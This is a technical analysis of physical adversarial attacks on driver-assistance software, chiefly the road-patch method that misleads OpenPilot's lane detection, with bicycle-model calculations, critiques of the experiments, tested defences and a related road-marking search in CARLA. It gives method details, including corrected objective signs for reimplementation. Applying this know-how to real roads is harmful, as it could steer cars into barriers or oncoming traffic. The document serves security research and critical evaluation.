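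The bicycle model gives almost the same figure for the 2017 RAV4 from the comma2k19 dataset. Toyota's *2017 RAV4* brochure lists a wheelbase of 104.7 inches, or 2.66 metres. The steering wheel turns about 16.9° for every degree at the front wheels, so a change of 1.25° at the steering wheel turns the front wheels by 0.074°, or 0.00129 radians. If the car made the whole change at once and held it for one frame, the lateral deviation would be:

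y = φ · (v · t)² / (2L) = 0.00129 · (20.1 · 0.05)² / (2 · 2.66) = 0.00025 m

That is a quarter of a millimetre, or 0.11 millimetres if the five steps are spread over the frame, as they would be in practice. A turn of 1.25° at the front wheels would move the car about 4 millimetres, so the published figure makes sense only if the limit applies to the angle of the steering wheel.

The car keeps drifting after the frame ends because its heading has changed slightly. If the network reads the next frame correctly and the steering returns to straight at the same rate, the remaining heading error is 0.03°. The car then drifts about one centimetre a second until the software corrects it, which is still harmless.

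A patch therefore has to mislead the network in many consecutive frames as the car moves further from its recorded path.

### How soon the car could leave its lane

The steering limit also sets a minimum time for leaving the lane, however well a patch works. Sato and colleagues do not publish this minimum, but it follows from the bicycle model. On a highway, they count the car as out of its lane once it has deviated 0.735 metres sideways, half the difference in width between a 3.6-metre lane and a 2.13-metre car (a RAV4 with its mirrors).

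Suppose that the car starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and that the steering wheel turns at the full permitted rate of 25° a second. The front wheels then turn at r = 25 / 16.9 = 1.48° a second, or 0.0258 radians a second. After t seconds, for small angles:

φ = r · t

θ = v · r · t² / (2L)

y = v² · r · t³ / (6L)

The last equation gives the time needed for a given deviation. At 65 mph (29 metres a second):

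t = ( 6 · L · y / (v² · r) )^(1/3) = ( 6 · 2.66 · 0.735 / (29² · 0.0258) )^(1/3) = 0.81 s

This is about 16 camera frames. It is less than a third of the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow for a driver to react. Most of the movement comes at the end, because the deviation grows with the cube of the time:

| Time | Steering wheel angle | Heading | Lateral acceleration | Lateral deviation |
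|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 5° | 0.3° | 1.6 m/s² | 0.01 m |
| 0.4 s | 10° | 1.3° | 3.3 m/s² | 0.09 m |
| 0.6 s | 15° | 2.9° | 4.9 m/s² | 0.29 m |
| 0.81 s | 20° | 5.3° | 6.7 m/s² | 0.735 m |

Because of the cube root, the result depends only weakly on the car's exact parameters. With a steering ratio of 16 instead of 16.9, the time falls by just over a hundredth of a second.

*Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping Assistance System*, a poster by Sato, Shen and colleagues on the first version of the method, reports that three attacked drives reached a deviation of 0.745 metres in 0.9 seconds at 126 km/h, 1.0 seconds at 105 km/h and 1.3 seconds at 72 km/h. For the same car and steering limit as above, the formula gives minimum times of 0.72, 0.81 and 1.05 seconds. The reported times are all about a quarter longer, which, because of the formula's cube root, corresponds to steering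 at roughly half the permitted rate throughout.

The calculated minimum is probably too short for a real car, since the tyres would slip. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) compares the steering angles that the kinematic model and a much more detailed vehicle model need to follow the same curves at different speeds. It concludes that the kinematic model is valid while lateral acceleration stays below 0.5µg, where µ is the road's friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

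On a dry road with µ close to 1, that limit is 4.9 m/s². The car in the table reaches it after 0.6 seconds, when it has completed less than half of its sideways movement. On a slippery road with µ at 0.5, it would reach the limit after 0.3 seconds, when it has moved less than 4 centimetres sideways. Such thresholds are only rough guides. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) repeats the 0.5µg rule, but for a bicycle model with simple tyre forces it cites one study that sets the limit at 0.4g and another that sets it at 0.2g.

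Under OpenPilot's steering limits, the car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move one metre sideways, according to *Safety*, a page in its current documentation. The page derives this figure from international standards, including ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), which covers lane keeping systems. That standard limits lateral acceleration to 3 m/s² and the average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) over any half second to 5 m/s³. A car whose lateral acceleration jumped to 2.5 m/s² and then to 3 m/s² half a second later would stay within both limits and move one metre in 0.88 seconds.

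Under the older limit of 0.25° per step, a car travelling at 29 metres a second can drift one metre in 0.90 seconds, so the two sets of rules allow almost the same drift at that speed. They differ at other speeds because a limit on the steering angle allows faster drift as the car's speed increases, while a limit on acceleration does not. In the table, the car leaves its lane with more than twice the lateral acceleration that ISO permits.

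### A differentiable substitute for the steering

Because OpenPilot's controller is not differentiable, Sato and colleagues optimise a surrogate objective based on the desired path.

Write ρₜ(d) for the sideways position of the desired path d metres ahead of the car in frame t, counting left as positive. The surrogate adds up the slope of the path over all frames and over a set of distances:

F = Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(d)

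A larger F bends the path to the left and a smaller F bends it to the right. The full objective also contains a penalty on the size of the alteration. As a quantity to minimise, it is:

−k · F + λ · ‖alteration‖

Here k is +1 for a deviation to the left and −1 for one to the right, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The published formulas differ from this in their signs. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), the first write-up of the method, adds the penalty to F and maximises the sum for a deviation to the left, which would reward a larger alteration. The later paper minimises F plus the penalty for the same deviation, although by its own explanation the slopes should be as large as possible. Anyone who reimplements the method from the printed equations needs to correct the signs.

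The network outputs points, not a curve, so the program has to fit a curve in a way that it can differentiate. For one lane line, let p be the list of sideways positions that the network outputs. Let V be a matrix with one row (1, d, d², d³) for each distance d. The least-squares fit then has the coefficients:

c = (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ p

The distances are the same in every frame, so the matrix in front of p is constant and each coefficient is a fixed weighted sum of the network's outputs. The program averages the coefficients of the left and right lines to get the desired path. It leaves out the weighting by confidence and the path that OpenPilot's network predicts directly.

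The first write-up justifies the use of slopes by saying that, for a car that follows the path exactly, they are essentially the wheel angles. This is only loosely true. In the bicycle model, the front wheel angle depends on how sharply the path curves, so it corresponds to the change in slope:

tan φ ≈ L · ρ″(d)

Two desired paths can have the same sum of slopes but require different steering. For example, a steady left bend with a radius of 200 metres has a slope that rises from 0 to 0.1 over the first 20 metres, while a straight line pointing 2.9° to the left has a slope of 0.05 everywhere. Evaluated at every metre from 0 to 20 metres ahead, the slopes of each path sum to 1.05. To follow the bend, the car has to hold its front wheels at 0.76°, but to follow the straight line, it has to turn once and then drive straight.

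The sum of the slopes at evenly spaced points gives roughly the sideways distance between the two ends of the path. F is therefore a better guide to which way the controller will steer than to how hard. The direction may be enough here, because the steering can change by only 1.25° per frame. Once the controller's command exceeds that limit, a sharper bend in the path makes no difference to the next frame.

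The surrogate's simplifications do not affect the calculated drive, because the complete lane centring software steers the car in every cycle, using its own path calculation and controller. The surrogate only guides changes to the patch.

### Combining the gradients of many frames

After one pass through the trace, the program has a full set of synthesised frames for the current patch. It then updates the patch as follows:

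1. It computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels of each frame and keeps the part that covers the patch.
2. It maps these gradients to the bird's-eye view, so that the same spot on the patch lines up in all of them.
3. It takes a weighted average, in which each frame counts in proportion to the number of patch pixels in the cropped picture.
4. It changes the patch using the average and Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel, and brings the result back within the permitted range.

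The program then repeats the whole drive with the new patch. It stops when the lateral deviation from the motion model is large enough.

Because the network carries information from one frame to the next, the objective for each frame depends on all the frames before it, and the gradients include this dependence. The weights in the third step keep the early frames from dominating the average. In those frames the whole patch is visible but far away and small.

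The averaging is approximate. With a level camera, a pixel that shows the road 40 metres ahead covers 64 times as much ground as one that shows it 10 metres ahead. An exact calculation would divide the distant pixel's gradient among all the patch pixels that contribute to it. Sato and colleagues instead map the gradient to the bird's-eye view as if it were an image, which gives each of those patch pixels the full value, so distant views of the patch get too much weight in the average.

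The researchers chose this shortcut to avoid differentiating the code that warps the images, and it also let them choose the weights freely. They argue it works because the scale hardly changes from one frame to the next. That holds for neighbouring frames, but at 20 metres a second a spot 40 metres ahead is only 10 metres ahead 30 frames later.

The procedure reduces the error in two ways. It gives more weight to frames in which the patch fills more of the picture, and it uses Adam, which largely cancels any constant exaggeration of a pixel's gradient. The shortcut matters most when different frames require different changes to the same pixel. If a patch pixel should be lighter in the distant view and darker in the close one, the distant view can have too much influence on the result.

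The update also leaves out part of the feedback loop. Sato and colleagues describe a search that alternates between updating the patch for the current frames and updating the car's path for the new patch. The program treats every viewpoint as fixed while it computes the gradients, so they don't include how a change to the patch would alter the steering in frame 5 and thus the view in frame 10. The program accounts for that effect only when it repeats the drive.

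A change that looks good from the old viewpoints may therefore have less effect from the new ones, so a round may not improve on the last. But a poor gradient cannot make a harmless patch appear to work, because the program scores each patch by the drift in the recalculated drive. If that drift is wrong, the error comes from the motion model or the synthesised frames.

The random term ε in the motion equation makes the search less dependent on one exact path. A real car would not follow the calculated path precisely, so a patch that works only from viewpoints along that path would be of little interest. The search adds normally distributed noise to the car's lateral position and heading. It also blurs the patch and the gradients to imitate a slightly out-of-focus camera.

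Because each state builds on the one before, even small noise spreads the paths apart. At 20 metres a second, random heading errors with a standard deviation of 0.1° per frame would typically shift the car sideways by about 9 centimetres after one second. The 0.1° figure is only an illustration, since Sato and colleagues do not give the size of their noise. The noise has a similar purpose to EoT, but it varies the viewpoints around a path that the steering has produced.

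Sato and colleagues report no running time for generating a patch, but they say that adversarial searches typically take thousands of rounds. A thousand rounds over two seconds of video (40 frames) would require 40,000 runs of the network and the controller, plus the gradient calculations. The frames in a round have to run one after another, because each depends on the steering in the frame before, but patches for different roads could be generated in parallel.

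### Where the synthesised frames go wrong

The bird's-eye view treats everything in the picture as part of a flat road, which gives objects above the road the wrong motion. Suppose the camera is at height h and moves sideways, and the picture shows a point at height z. The synthesised frame moves that point by only a fraction of the correct distance:

synthesised shift = (1 − z/h) · correct shift

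With a camera 1.2 metres above the road, a point 0.6 metres high therefore moves only half as far in the image as it should. If the point is 10 metres ahead, the focal length is 900 pixels and the camera moves half a metre sideways, it shifts by 22.5 pixels instead of 45. Points near the height of the camera hardly move at all.

Turning the camera on the spot causes no flat-road error, because it moves each pixel by an amount that does not depend on distance. But in the bicycle model a car turns about a line through its rear axle, so a turn also moves the camera sideways. If the camera is 2 metres ahead of the axle, a turn of 5° moves it 17 centimetres, and the flat-road error applies to that movement.

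The traces that Sato and colleagues studied reduce the errors from raised objects, because they show free-flowing traffic with a gap of at least five seconds to the vehicle in front. At 29 metres a second this gap is 145 metres, and moving the camera half a metre shifts a vehicle that far away by only 3 pixels. Most roadside objects lie outside the cropped picture, but vehicles in the next lane and barriers close to the road can still appear in it with the wrong motion.

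The road itself may not be flat. If it rises by 0.6 metres over the next 40 metres, the lane lines that the network has to detect are 0.6 metres above the assumed plane at that distance. They then move half as far as they should, about 6 pixels instead of 11. In a dip, they move too far.

Small calibration errors matter much less here. When the camera moves half a metre sideways, a point 60 metres ahead shifts by 7.5 pixels, and misplacing the horizon by one pixel changes that shift by less than half a pixel.

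The redrawn picture also has gaps at its edges, where the new viewpoint includes areas that the recorded camera did not capture. A sideways move opens the widest gap near the car, because one metre of movement shifts a point 5 metres ahead by 180 pixels but a point 40 metres ahead by only 23. A turn opens a gap along the full height of the picture. In an example from Sato and colleagues with a shift of 1 metre and a rotation of 10°, parts of the edge are missing and the picture is visibly distorted. The cropped area is complete, which they consider enough for their purpose.

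That example covers the range needed for a highway lane departure. In the calculation above, the car leaves its lane with a lateral deviation of 0.735 metres and a heading of 5.3°. By then a real car would also lean in the turn and tilt its camera, but the shift and rotation keep the synthesised view level. If the calculation continues after the car crosses the line, the gaps move towards the cropped area and the errors for raised objects grow in proportion to the lateral deviation. The method is therefore better at predicting whether and when a car would leave its lane than where it would end up afterwards.

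## What the road patch experiments tested and what they left untested

Sato and colleagues tested the road patch method on recorded drives, on a miniature road, in a simulator and in a real car. None of these tests combined a physical patch, a moving camera and a real car. Each one left out or replaced part of the feedback loop:

| Test | Input to the driving software | What moved the car | Did the steering change the next input? |
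|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Frames synthesised from a trace | Kinematic bicycle model | Yes |
| Miniature road | Real pictures of a printed road and patch | Nothing, as the camera stood still | No |
| LGSVL simulator | Rendered frames | A game engine's physics | Yes |
| Real car | Lane detections taken from the simulator | A Toyota Camry | No |

### Scores on recorded drives

The largest test used 40 ten-second clips that the researchers picked by hand from comma2k19, half from highways and half from local roads. For each clip they generated one patch to push the car left and another to push it right, for 80 scenarios in total. An attack succeeded if it moved the car sideways by at least 0.735 metres on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. The distance is shorter for local roads because the researchers assumed their lanes were only 2.7 metres wide.

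The time limit represents how long a driver needs to notice the problem and take over. It comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which gives average times of 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act on it. These figures are for braking, but Sato and colleagues argue that they also apply to steering when the software is steering the car, because the driver then has to start steering from rest, as drivers normally do with braking. They chose the shortest of several official figures; British guidance and the US National Safety Council both use 3 seconds.

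With the strongest penalty on the size of the alteration, 78 of the 80 attacks succeeded (97.5%), after 0.90 seconds on average. With two weaker penalties, all 80 succeeded, after 0.89 seconds on average. The steering limit hardly allows anything faster, since it sets a minimum of 0.81 seconds on a highway at 65 mph and, by the same formula, 0.76 seconds for a drift of 0.285 metres at 45 mph. In *WIP*, a workshop paper on further tests of the method, Sato, Shen and colleagues point out that if the drift takes one second and the driver needs 0.75 seconds to act, the driver has only a quarter of a second to recognise the danger.

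The success rates show that the search reliably finds a patch that works on synthesised frames. They are much weaker evidence of how a patch would affect a real car, because the researchers scored each patch with the same trace, frame-redrawing method and motion model they used to generate it. The search stops when the calculated deviation is large enough, so a high score is expected whenever it finishes. If the method moved the lane lines wrongly or turned the car too sharply, the same error would affect both the search and the score.

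### The comparison with expectation over transformation

Sato and colleagues tested whether modelling the car's motion helps by comparing their patches with patches from a single-frame version of EoT. This version kept the surrogate objective but optimised the patch for random viewpoints around one recorded frame. The viewpoints varied sideways by up to 0.735 metres on highways and 0.285 metres on local roads, and in angle by up to 5.8°. They repeated the search for each frame that showed the whole patch, usually the first four, and kept the best result. They also tried plain white lines in the same area of road, testing every combination of end points at 20-centimetre intervals and again keeping the best.

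| Length of the altered area | Road patch method | Single-frame EoT | White lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

The 90.75% entry must contain a small error, because 90.75% of 80 scenarios is not a whole number, but the overall pattern does not depend on it. The road patch method's advantage is largest for short patches, which give the optimiser less area and less time to work with.

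At 65 mph, a car takes 0.66 seconds to reach the far end of a 12-metre patch that starts 7 metres ahead. It needs at least 0.81 seconds to leave its lane, so any successful attack at this speed and patch length includes some drift after the car has passed the patch. The drift continues because the car is already pointing out of the lane and the steering needs time to turn it back. A method that accounts for the car's motion can exploit this, whereas EoT only optimises each view of the patch to be as misleading as possible.

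The comparison does not isolate the value of the motion model, because the road patch method also combines gradients from the whole drive, while this version of EoT uses one frame at a time. A closer comparison would optimise the patch over all the recorded frames with the car fixed to its recorded path, as the billboard searches do. Single-frame EoT was a weak baseline, since it did worse than plain white lines at every length. The scores also came from the same synthesised drives that the road patch method had used in its search, which gave that method an advantage.

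### Random errors in the motion model

The researchers also tested the finished patches with random errors in the motion model. They based the size of the errors on an earlier study, in which the kinematic bicycle model misplaced the car by about 8 centimetres per tenth of a second. The steering software runs every hundredth of a second, so they estimated an error of 8 millimetres per step. At each step they moved the car by random distances sideways and along the road, with every distance up to a maximum equally likely.

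The second column of the table below gives the standard deviation of the sideways drift that these random errors alone would cause in 0.8 seconds, or 80 steps. These values do not come from the paper.

| Maximum error per step | Drift from the errors alone | Success rate | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 cm | 6 cm | 97.5% | 0.869 s |
| 2.4 cm | 12 cm | 97.5% | 0.830 s |
| 4.8 cm | 25 cm | 97.5% | 0.795 s |
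| 9.6 cm | 50 cm | 95% | 0.804 s |

The patches still worked when the car was well away from the positions used in the search. The root-mean-square difference between its actual and expected positions was 34 centimetres at the lowest noise level and 1 metre at the highest. In a second test, the researchers started the car from 27 positions across the lane and along the road, with errors of up to 2.4 centimetres per step. The success rate was 98–100% from the lane centre and at least 88% from the edges of the lane.

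The results at the two highest noise levels are hard to interpret. On a local road, a deviation of 28.5 centimetres counts as a success, and random errors could often cause that much deviation without any patch. This may also explain why successful attacks became faster as the noise increased. A run with the same noise and no patch would have shown how many of the successes were due to chance, but Sato and colleagues do not report one.

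Random errors also largely cancel out. If the car were misplaced by 8 millimetres to the same side in each of 80 steps, the total would be 64 centimetres, ten times the drift from random errors of up to 1.2 centimetres per step. The test therefore greatly understates the effect of errors that always point the same way, such as those from tyre slip in a hard turn.

### Tyre slip

How much the tyres slip depends mainly on the lateral acceleration. If the front wheels turn at a constant rate from straight ahead, the bicycle model gives a simple relation between the lateral deviation y after t seconds and the lateral acceleration a at that moment:

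a = 6 · y / t²

The fastest possible highway departure ends at an acceleration of 6.7 m/s², but the kinematic model holds only up to 4.9 m/s² on a dry road. A highway attack that took the average time of 0.89 seconds would end at 5.6 m/s², still above the limit. On a local road at 45 mph, the fastest departure ends at 3.0 m/s² because the car has less distance to cover. The objection therefore applies mainly to the highway half of the 80 scenarios. On a slippery road, the limit is about half as high, so the objection would apply to both halves.

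A standard textbook formula gives a rough idea of the size of the error. In a steady turn of radius R, a car with slipping tyres typically needs more steering than the kinematic model predicts:

φ = L / R + K · a

The constant K is called the understeer gradient. Since a is v²/R, the formula can be solved for the sharpness of the turn:

1 / R = φ / (L + K · v²)

The kinematic model sets K to zero, so it makes the turn too sharp by a factor of (L + K · v²) / L. Suppose that K is 2° for each g of lateral acceleration, or 0.0036 radians per m/s². This value is only an illustration, as cars differ. For the RAV4 at 29 metres a second, the factor is:

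(2.66 + 0.0036 · 29²) / 2.66 = 2.1

The real car would turn less than half as sharply as the calculated one. But the time it needs to leave the lane grows only with the cube root of this factor, from 0.81 to about 1.05 seconds. The real time would be somewhat longer, because the formula leaves out the moment tyres need to build up sideways force. Tyre slip therefore makes the published times too short for highways, but tyre slip alone would still let the car leave its lane long before the 2.5 seconds the driver needs to react.

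The slower drift also changes what the camera records. After 0.81 seconds the slipping car would be about 34 centimetres from its original path, while the motion model predicts 73.5 centimetres. The patch would therefore have to work from positions up to 39 centimetres away from the positions used in the search. The noise tests covered differences of this size, which is some evidence that the patch would still work.

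### The simulator as an independent check

The trace scores rely on two parts of the method without testing them, and the LGSVL simulator replaced both. It renders each frame from a 3D scene, so there are no stretched objects or missing edges. It calculates the car's motion with the physics engine of Unity, a game engine. According to Sato and colleagues, this physics engine simulates the contact between tyres and road.

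The experiments used two scenes. On a highway, a car travelling at 65 mph had a concrete barrier on its left, and on a local road, a car travelling at 45 mph met an oncoming truck. The car started 50 or 100 metres before the patch, at one of nine positions across the lane. OpenPilot first steered it towards the lane centre. When the patch took effect, the car swung left and hit the barrier or the truck in every run. Without a patch, its largest deviation averaged no more than 1.8 centimetres.

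On the highway, the attack took 0.97 seconds to make the car deviate 0.76 metres. By the relation above, the final lateral acceleration is 4.8 m/s², just inside the range of the kinematic model. The kinematic minimum time for that distance is 0.82 seconds, or about 1.06 seconds with the same allowance for slip as above. The simulated time lies between the two, but it does not show how much the tyres slipped, because the car would also have taken longer if the software had steered less than the limit allows. On the local road, the attack took 1.36 seconds.

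These results partly answer the objection about tyre slip. A patch caused a simulated car with modelled tyres to leave its lane in about a second, using frames that the researchers had not synthesised, so distortions in the redrawn frames are unlikely to explain the whole effect. How fully the results answer the objection depends on how realistic the engine's tyres are near their limit of grip, which the study did not check against a real car.

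The simulator test also used a different set-up from the trace tests. The patch was 70 metres long, about twice the length of the longest one on the recorded drives, and the software was OpenPilot 0.6.6 instead of 0.7.0. Neither simulated road was among the 80 scenarios. Sato and colleagues do not compare the motion model's predicted path for a patch with the path in LGSVL for the same patch, a comparison that would have measured the method's error directly. The test shows that a patch can work in a simulator, but not how accurately synthesised frames predict when a patch will work.

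The number of simulator runs is unclear. The text describes 18 starting positions with ten runs each, or 180 runs per scene, but the results table lists 100 out of 100. The success rate is 100% either way. Repeated runs from the same position add little information, because the largest deviation on the highway had a standard deviation of only about 5 millimetres, so the evidence is effectively 18 starting positions in each of two scenes.

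### The miniature road

Both closed-loop tests used digital pictures of the patch. To check whether a real camera would capture it the same way, Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale, representing a patch 12 metres long, and placed OpenPilot's camera in front of them. Since the camera did not move, they compared steering angles instead of lateral deviations.

The search had predicted a desired steering angle of 23.4° to the left for this view. The software's desired angle was 24.5° to the left with the printed patch and 0.9° to the right without it. Such a close match wasn't necessary, because the steering limit means that a desired angle of 15° or 30° would have turned the wheel just as far before the next frame. The direction and persistence of the error matter far more than its exact size.

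The error persisted when the researchers changed the light and moved the camera. Across 12 lighting conditions it stayed between 20.2° and 24.5°, and was lowest in the two darkest. The brightest condition was 1,210 lux, similar to noon on an overcast day. Bright sunlight is about 90 times stronger, although the camera's automatic exposure would compensate for some of the difference. Across 45 camera positions, which represented distances of 5 to 9 metres and almost the whole width of the lane, the error ranged from 23.2° to 26.1°.

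The miniature experiment supports the claim that a printed patch affects the lane detection network much as a digital one does. It leaves out vibration and motion blur, and it gives the network an unrealistically steady view, so the information carried over between frames could settle on a single image.

### The trials in a real car

The only test with a real vehicle used a 2019 Toyota Camry with OpenPilot on a rarely used dead-end road. The researchers placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane and drove at 28 mph (45 km/h), the lowest speed at which OpenPilot would engage. They replaced the output of the lane detection network with a sequence of false lane lines taken from an attack in the simulator at the same speed, so the test involved no patch on the road.

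The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with false lane lines, five times with its front and five times with its side. It never touched them in the ten trials without false lane lines. Sato and colleagues attribute the differences between collisions to randomness in the car's control and to small differences in when they switched on OpenPilot and the attack.

The false lane lines came from a fixed sequence, so this was an open-loop test of perception. If the car turned more slowly than the simulated one, it still received the lane lines meant for the simulated car's position. The trials therefore show that a sustained lane detection error leads to a collision with a real steering system and real tyres, but not that a patch could sustain the error as the real car moved. They also provide little evidence about tyre slip, because at this speed, with the RAV4's figures, even full-rate steering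 would produce a lateral acceleration of only about 2.2 m/s² by the time the car had moved 0.735 metres.

The trials did add something that the simulator lacked, the car's other safety features. None prevented a collision:

- Lane departure warning stayed silent because it relies on the same lane detections as the steering.
- Adaptive cruise control found no vehicle ahead to follow, so it did not slow down.
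- Forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.
- Automatic emergency braking never activated.

Sato and colleagues suspect that Toyota's emergency braking responds only when a collision is extremely likely, which avoids unnecessary sudden stops. The choice of obstacle may also have affected the results. In the workshop paper, they acknowledge that their boxes were smaller than the objects used in the crash tests they modeled theirs on, and cardboard reflects radar only weakly. Ten trials with light boxes provide little evidence of how emergency braking would respond to a truck or a concrete barrier.

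The researchers list as a limitation that they did not run a complete test, in which a real car drives over a patch on the road. They say this would have been dangerous at the lowest speed at which OpenPilot engages, and that they had no access to a private test site.

### Defences tested on the recorded drives

Sato and colleagues used the same 80 scenarios to test five defences that change each frame before it reaches the network. They chose methods that need no retraining of the network:

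- JPEG compression, at six quality settings
- fewer brightness levels per colour, from 7 bits down to 2
- random noise added to every pixel
- median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings
- an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the picture and rebuilds it, trained on other drives from comma2k19

For each setting, the experiments measured how often the attack succeeded and how often the car stayed in its lane without an attack. Every defense method reduced the attack's success at some setting, but those settings also made normal driving worse. At settings where the car stayed in its lane in every drive without an attack, 99–100% of the attacks still succeeded.

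The researchers suggest that defences such as compression and blurring are meant for faint noise that people cannot see. A road patch is large and its pattern is visible, so these defences leave much of it intact. The lane lines that the network needs are also visible marks on the road, so processing that removes the patch would probably damage them too.

The result counts against these five methods because the researchers had not adapted the patches to any of them. A search that accounted for the defence would presumably find patches that work at least as well. The test does not cover defences that change the network, such as adversarial training, in which developers add altered images to the training data.

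Sato and colleagues also discuss checking the camera's lane lines against a second source. A laser scanner can detect painted lines from their reflections, but they considered it too expensive for privately owned cars, at $4,000 or more at the time. A detailed map could supply the true position of the lane, but this check would raise false alarms because the map and the camera also disagree when the car's estimated position is slightly wrong or the network makes an ordinary mistake.

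In the workshop paper, Sato and colleagues planned a detector that would warn the driver of suspicious road surfaces. The warning would have to come at least 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane. At 29 metres a second, with a drift that takes 0.9 seconds, the patch is still about 53 metres away at that point. In a camera 1.2 metres above the road with a focal length of 900 pixels, a 36-metre patch at that distance covers about eight rows of pixels. The detector would have to identify a dangerous patch from those rows without reacting to every ordinary repair.

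### Other versions of OpenPilot

The researchers acknowledge that their results may not apply to other driving software, because OpenPilot was the only production system whose code they could study. They tested three versions of it, all of which steer by detecting lane lines, and generated new patches for each. The attack succeeded in all 80 scenarios on versions 0.7.0 and 0.5.9 and in 90% on version 0.6.6. Patches made for one version worked on the others 63% of the time on average.

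Since 2021, OpenPilot has steered with models trained end to end, which do not use lane lines, according to *openpilot 0.11*, a 2026 release note from its developer, comma. The current software still detects lane lines, but only to display them. A separate network, the driving policy, chooses the car's actions from the last two seconds of video. A patch that bends the detected lane lines would therefore change the display but might not change the steering.

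The newer software could still be vulnerable, because a search could target the policy's output directly, as it can with any end-to-end network. One second into a drift, half of the video that the policy uses would still date from before the drift began. This might weaken the effect of a patch, but the 2020 experiments cannot show whether it does.

Comma's training methods are more closely connected to the road patch study. Until recently the company trained its models in a "reprojective" simulator, which redraws recorded video from new viewpoints using hand-coded geometry. According to the release note, hand-coded simulators have a serious problem because the driving model learns to exploit flaws in the simulated pictures. The road patch method's optimiser could exploit such flaws too.

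Comma replaced this simulator in two steps. With *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, it began using a world model to plan the driving that the policy learns from. A world model is a network that predicts the next video frames from past frames and the car's actions. In version 0.11, the world model also generates the training video. It has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving. During policy training, comma disturbs the simulated car's steering and lateral acceleration and adds delays, so the policy learns to recover. In *openpilot 0.10.3*, comma changed these disturbances to start from zero in each simulated drive. This training should help the car recover from drift of any cause, but a patch also alters the images the policy needs to recover.

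The steering limits matter for every version because they apply whatever the network outputs. In an older post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma explains that the software's safety does not depend on the neural network, since a separate device between the computer and the car restricts the commands. The current limits follow ISO's caps on lateral acceleration and its rate of change.

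Under these limits, a car whose lateral acceleration rises steadily at the maximum rate and then stays at 3 m/s² moves 0.285 metres sideways in 0.70 seconds and 0.735 metres in 0.98 seconds. A patch that completely misled the network could therefore still make it steer the car out of its lane in about a second. The kinematic model is also valid at 3 m/s² on a dry road, so tyre slip would be less of a concern in a new study on synthesised frames.

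Comma and the researchers disagree about whether this second gives a driver enough time to react. Comma's documentation page *Safety* requires that the car never change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely, and it presents the current limits as meeting that requirement. The page assumes that the driver is alert, and a camera in the car monitors the driver for distraction. Sato and colleagues allow 2.5 seconds for the driver to react and cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. If 2.5 seconds is closer to the truth, the steering limits slow an attack but do not give most drivers time to stop it.

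## Drawing road markings into several recorded trajectories

The road patch method calculates the attacked car's position and redraws each recorded frame from there. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, accounted for the change in the car's view without calculating its position. They recorded a few drives along the same stretch of road with small disturbances to the steering, and searched for road markings that mislead the software in all of them. The program draws the markings into the frames without changing the recorded viewpoints. If the drives are spread widely enough, some recorded viewpoints will be close to those of a car that the markings have pushed off course.

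The markings are one to five rectangles on the road surface. The driving software is an end-to-end steering network, and all the drives took place in the CARLA simulator.

### The earlier search, with a simulator run at every step

Yang and colleagues wanted to replace a slower search that some of them had helped develop. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) drew one or two parallel black lines on a simulated road and tested a grid of positions and angles, running the simulator once for each combination. A single line took about 375 runs. In a follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) calculated that two independent lines would take 12,960 runs at the same resolution. They estimated that this would take 45 days for one driving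 scenario, although at their stated 20 to 40 seconds per run it would take three to six days.

They therefore switched to Bayesian optimisation, a method for maximising a function that is expensive to evaluate and has no usable gradient. It fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the scores of the patterns tried so far. For any untried pattern, the model gives an expected score μ and an uncertainty σ. The next run goes to the pattern with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, y:

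EI = (μ − y) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − y) / σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the model predicts that one pattern will equal the best score, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and that another will score 1 point lower, with an uncertainty of 2. Their expected improvements are 0.20 and 0.40, so the search tries the second pattern because its greater uncertainty outweighs its lower predicted score.

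Each search used 1,000 simulator runs, 400 with random patterns and 600 with patterns chosen by this rule. This method found more successful patterns than a grid or random search of the same length.

The collision rate depended heavily on the score used to guide the search. Boloor and colleagues first used the sum of the steering angles, but a car that swerves left and then steers back can have nearly the same sum as one that never left its lane. On a right turn, searches with this score caused collisions in 9.5% of the 600 guided runs. Summing the absolute differences from the car's normal steering instead raised the rate to 95.2%.

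The search was slow because every score came from a closed-loop run. Yang and colleagues report that this method took 7 to 25 hours per scenario.

### Drawing the rectangles into a frame

Yang and colleagues define the rectangles on a square canvas that shows the road from above. Each rectangle has four shape parameters (width, length, sideways offset and rotation) and three colour parameters, so a pattern has 7 to 35 in total. They also tested a single black rectangle with only the four shape parameters.

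A mask Mₖ records which canvas pixels rectangle k covers. It is 1 inside the rectangle, 0 outside and in between for pixels on the edge. Where rectangles overlap, the later one hides the earlier one. A visibility function Vₖ keeps track of this, starting from the last of the K rectangles, for which it equals the mask:

Vₖ = Mₖ · (1 − Vₖ₊₁) · (1 − Vₖ₊₂) · … · (1 − V_K)

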